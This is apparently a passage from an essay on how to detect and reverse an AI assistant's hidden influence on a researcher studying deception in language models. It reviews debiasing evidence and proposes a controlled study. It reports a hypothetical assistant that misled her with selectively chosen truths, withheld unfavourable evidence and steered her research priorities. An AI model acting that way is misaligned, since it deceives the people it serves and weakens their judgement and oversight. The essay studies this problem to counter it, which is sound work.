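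This explanation remains untested. Spearing's participants read a text, while Williams-Ceci's wrote one, which may also matter. It would help to know whether writers change their minds back when shown the best arguments the assistant left out.

Hanna's research agenda is much more like the essays than the article. Every reason she has for studying larger models may be true, and the AI may have misled her only by saying little about long tasks. Telling her that the AI was biased doesn't give her a reason to study long tasks. Someone has to make a detailed case for them, preferably with results from a small pilot study, because she already has nine months of encouraging results from her work on larger models. Her definition has no false statement to retract either, but a striking case of a model misleading someone with true statements could serve much the same purpose as a refutation.

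### Considering the opposite

A person can also deliberately look for the missing arguments. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people to do this in two experiments, one on judging new evidence about social issues and one on testing impressions of someone's personality. Doing so reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Lord and colleagues argue that these biases come from failing to think of other possibilities, which good intentions alone don't bring to mind.

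In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested whether arguing against a suggested price reduces its influence. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German car mechanics and dealers, said he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked what it was really worth. The experts could inspect the car, but those who heard the higher price valued it at an average of 1,043 marks more than those who heard the lower one. In another group, the experimenter asked for arguments against his price before the experts gave their own, and the gap was 347 marks, about a third as large.

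Mussweiler and colleagues say that people can use this method without knowing the direction or size of the bias. That seems right about the size, but these experts had a hint about the direction, because the experimenter had told them that a friend thought his price was too high, or too low.

The method can also overcorrect. In a second experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events after considering either 20% or 80%. Without further instructions, their estimates were 0.76 standard deviations higher after the larger number. When students listed three arguments that pointed away from the number they had seen, their estimates were 0.38 standard deviations lower after the larger number. These figures are rough because each group had only about ten students. But the arguments seem to have pushed estimates away from the number while the number still pulled them toward it,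 so the two effects cancel out only if they are equally strong.

It is also unclear why the method works. The results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* fit poorly with the selective retrieval theory that inspired the method, though debiasing did reduce anchoring in that study. Considering the opposite has had mixed results in tests on other biases. Some evidence suggests that training can help professionals whose work is closer to Hanna's. In *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report a benefit for people who assess risks to a whole country.

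Hanna could challenge her 70% figure by listing kinds of deception her tests would miss. If she thought of misleading people with selected truths, she would also find the problem with her definition. She could challenge her agenda by writing the best plan she can for a lab that isn't allowed to run more experiments on larger models. But she can only argue against an idea she has identified, so this probably won't work on her intuition about messy results.

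### Deriving a result again

Hanna could put away her old argument for the 70% and derive the number again from premises she writes down:

1. An answer is deceptive if the model represents it internally as false.
2. The answers she planted resemble deceptive answers in ordinary use.
3. The tests caught 70 of 100 planted answers.

The estimate follows from these premises. Writing them down shows that the definition is an assumption a colleague could reject, though it doesn't show that any of the premises is wrong. Hanna can then work out how much the estimate depends on the definition. If a share *s* of deceptive answers mislead with selected truths, and her tests miss all of those, the real detection rate is 0.7 × (1 − *s*). If the lab requires a rate of at least 60%, the tests fall short if *s* is more than 1/7 (about 14%), so she needs to measure *s*.

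The experiments on retraction and anchoring did not test this remedy, so its effect on R is unknown. It might backfire if Hanna rehearses her old reasons as she works, since students in the firefighter study who explained a theory were more likely to keep believing it after debriefing. It would be better for a colleague who has never seen her argument to do the derivation. The method works well for estimates and theorems and can expose a questionable definition, but it can't show whether the result was worth deriving.

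### Records made at the time

The University of Bayreuth team recommends keeping records during the work. With such records, Hanna would not have to rely on her memory of what the AI contributed. The most useful record would contain her answer before she consulted the AI, the AI's answer, and her answer afterwards. If she had written 45% before the conversation and 70% after it, she would know the direction and size of the first change, which she could not learn from a general warning.

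Such a record wouldn't prevent the influence, since people in Glickman and Sharot's experiment drifted towards the AI's bias even though they always answered before seeing its answer. A log also contains only what the AI said, so auditors must compare it with the evidence available to the AI to find what the AI left out.

Good records would cover most of Hanna's claims and estimates, and the moments when she adopted the definition and the agenda. No single entry would record an intuition that formed gradually over hundreds of conversations. Hanna also can't go back and write down what she thought nine months ago, so keeping records will mainly help researchers who start before anything has gone wrong.

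### Asking people the AI has not influenced

Forensic scientists have a similar problem. A fingerprint examiner should compare two prints without being swayed by news that the suspect has confessed. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after researchers led them to believe the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

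Some forensic laboratories try to prevent this by controlling what examiners know and when they learn it. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the crime scene evidence and notes its features before seeing the suspect's fingerprints, then documents any later change to the first analysis. An expanded version, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, orders the remaining information so that examiners start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. The fingerprint unit described in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* hides names and other irrelevant details from its examiners. It is also considering hiding the software's score for each possible match, which can influence examiners.

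A lab could follow the same procedure with three unexposed researchers. It would first ask them what a test for deception ought to catch. Asking whether Hanna's definition is right would be a mistake similar to asking witnesses whether they recognize a particular suspect in a video, when Dror recommends asking whether they recognize anyone. The researchers would then read a varied set of model answers, without Hanna's labels or test scores, and mark the deceptive ones. After that, they would see her definition and results and record every change of mind. If they had marked some selected truths as deceptive, the lab would have found the gap in the definition without having to work out how the AI influenced Hanna.

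The lab could also ask them what they would study next and which results look promising, so this remedy can cover all five things Hanna took from the AI. It doesn't depend on her noticing anything, but it changes the lab's judgement and may not change hers.

There is better evidence for the problem than for this solution. *CSI*, a review by psychologists of research on forensic examiners, criticizes the studies for using small samples and not measuring accuracy. The studies show that context changes examiners' judgements, but not how often withholding it would make those judgements right. Research also differs from fingerprinting because much of the context is relevant to the judgement. People who know nothing about Hanna's work may miss problems that she had good reasons to worry about.

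### When everyone uses the same AI

Unexposed researchers could become scarce. Suppose 90% of the 300 researchers in a hypothetical field have worked with the same AI, which leaves 30 who haven't. If a third of those 30 have built on papers that contain its ideas, 20 remain. If one in ten of those 20 knows enough about deception tests to help Hanna, the lab can ask two people.

The two people who remain may also differ from Hanna for reasons unrelated to the AI. For example, they might be new to the field or refuse to use AI on principle. Their answers would then be a poor guide to what she would have thought without the AI.

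Asking many exposed researchers doesn't solve the problem, because they may share the same errors. If the errors of *n* reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, their average judgement is only as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. With ten reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8. Dror makes a related argument that the justice system's safeguards, which should rarely fail together, can do so when one person's bias affects the next person's work.

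A lab could keep some researchers unexposed to an AI's ideas on a particular question without asking them to give up AI. These researchers could use it to write code but work out their own definition of deception and research plan before reading anyone else's. This would be slower, and a manager might find it hard to justify while the AI still seems reliable. Giving different teams different AI systems would be easier, but would help only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes.

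### Help from a second AI

A second AI could do much of the checking quickly. It could search Hanna's logs for ideas that the first AI introduced, run her tests in Finnish and look for evidence that the first AI left out. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. The effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without counterevidence, which suggests that a second AI helps the way any other specific refutation does.

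In a month-long study, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake and then discussed them with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose by 21% during these conversations. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15.3% lower than at the start. All the participants used the chatbot, so the decline could partly reflect boredom with the task. If people got worse because they relied on the chatbot, Hanna might also get worse at finding errors herself while a second AI finds them for her.

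She would also have to decide whether to trust the second AI. If it comes from the same developer or learned from similar data, it may share the first one's slant and confirm its mistakes. It is most useful for work she can check, such as finding a passage in a log. Asking it which neglected areas deserve more attention is riskier, because it could steer her by choosing what to list, as the first AI did.

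### What it would mean to undo the influence

Undoing the AI's influence on Hanna could mean that her mind ends up as it would have been without the AI, that her judgements match those of unexposed researchers, or that her field's decisions no longer depend on what the AI told her.

Fully undoing the AI's influence on Hanna is neither realistic nor desirable. She can't unlearn the AI's ideas on request, and nobody knows what she would have thought without them. A full reversal would also take away nine months of experience and everything true that the AI taught her.

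Exposed researchers can, at least sometimes, come to make the same judgements as unexposed ones. In Ecker's first experiment, R was only 0.02 after people read both a correction of the claim and an attack on its source. The two groups should also agree fairly closely about the detection rate once someone has measured it properly. But no experiment has shown that this happens with a definition or a research agenda, and nobody could confirm it for Hanna alone. Unexposed researchers can also be wrong, so matching them isn't always an improvement.

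Labs should mainly aim to make their decisions independent of the AI, because they can do this even if Hanna never changes her mind. Before releasing a model, a lab can ask another team to measure detection under both her definition and a rival one. If the model meets the lab's standard under both, the choice of definition doesn't affect the release. If it meets the standard only under hers, the decision still depends on an idea from the AI, and the lab should wait until it has better grounds for the definition.

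This works for releases, budgets and other decisions that somebody consciously makes. It works less well for a research agenda, because nobody decides each month not to study long tasks. A lab could force itself to decide by setting aside part of its budget for neglected questions and letting people outside Hanna's team choose them. Some of that money would go to poor ideas, but the lab would get some evidence about work that the AI had steered it away from.

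### An experiment with researchers

Experimenters could measure residual influence in people like Hanna by randomly assigning researchers to one of two AI assistants for six weeks of work on deception in language models. One assistant would favour Hanna's definition of deception and experiments on larger models. The other would favour a definition based on what the listener comes to believe, and experiments on long tasks. Each would mainly mention evidence for its own side. A control group would do the same work without an assistant.

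After six weeks, half of the people with each assistant would learn from a truthful audit report that their assistant had withheld unfavourable evidence, but not which of their beliefs this had affected. The other half would see the report only after the study ended. Everyone would answer the same questions just before the report, a week later and again three months later, to check for a sleeper effect.

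| What the AI might influence | What the experimenters would measure |
| --- | --- |
| Factual claim | The probability that English results carry over to other languages |
| Estimate | The share of deceptive answers that the tests catch |
| Framing | Which of 40 model answers count as deceptive |
| Research priority | How people divide a small real grant between larger models and long tasks |
| Intuition | Which of 20 unlabelled plots of results deserve a follow-up |

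The gap between people with opposite assistants would measure how much the assistants had influenced them. R would be the gap among people who read the audit report divided by the gap, on the same date, among those who did not. The control group is still necessary because both assistants might push people in the same direction, for instance by making everyone too confident in the tests, and the gap would not measure this.

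The main difficulty is finding enough researchers. The study would need 320, with 64 in each of the five groups, whereas Chen and colleagues recruited 28 for their comparison with AI agents. Even 320 might be too few. If the gap was one standard deviation without the report and half of one with it, R would be 0.5, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the experimenters would know that some influence remained but have little idea how much.

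They could collect more data from each person by covering several separate topics and randomly varying the assistant's slant between topics. Many of the participants could be graduate students in machine learning, though they would have less experience than Hanna. If R were well above zero, a second study could compare remedies, such as specific refutation and considering the opposite, in people who had all read the audit report.

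Participants would have to agree beforehand to work with an assistant that might be slanted. Because this warns them, the experiment might underestimate how much influence remains when the slant comes as a surprise. A general debriefing probably wouldn't be enough to undo the assistant's influence, so the experimenters should give everyone the evidence their assistant had withheld, topic by topic, and then repeat the questions to check whether it had helped.
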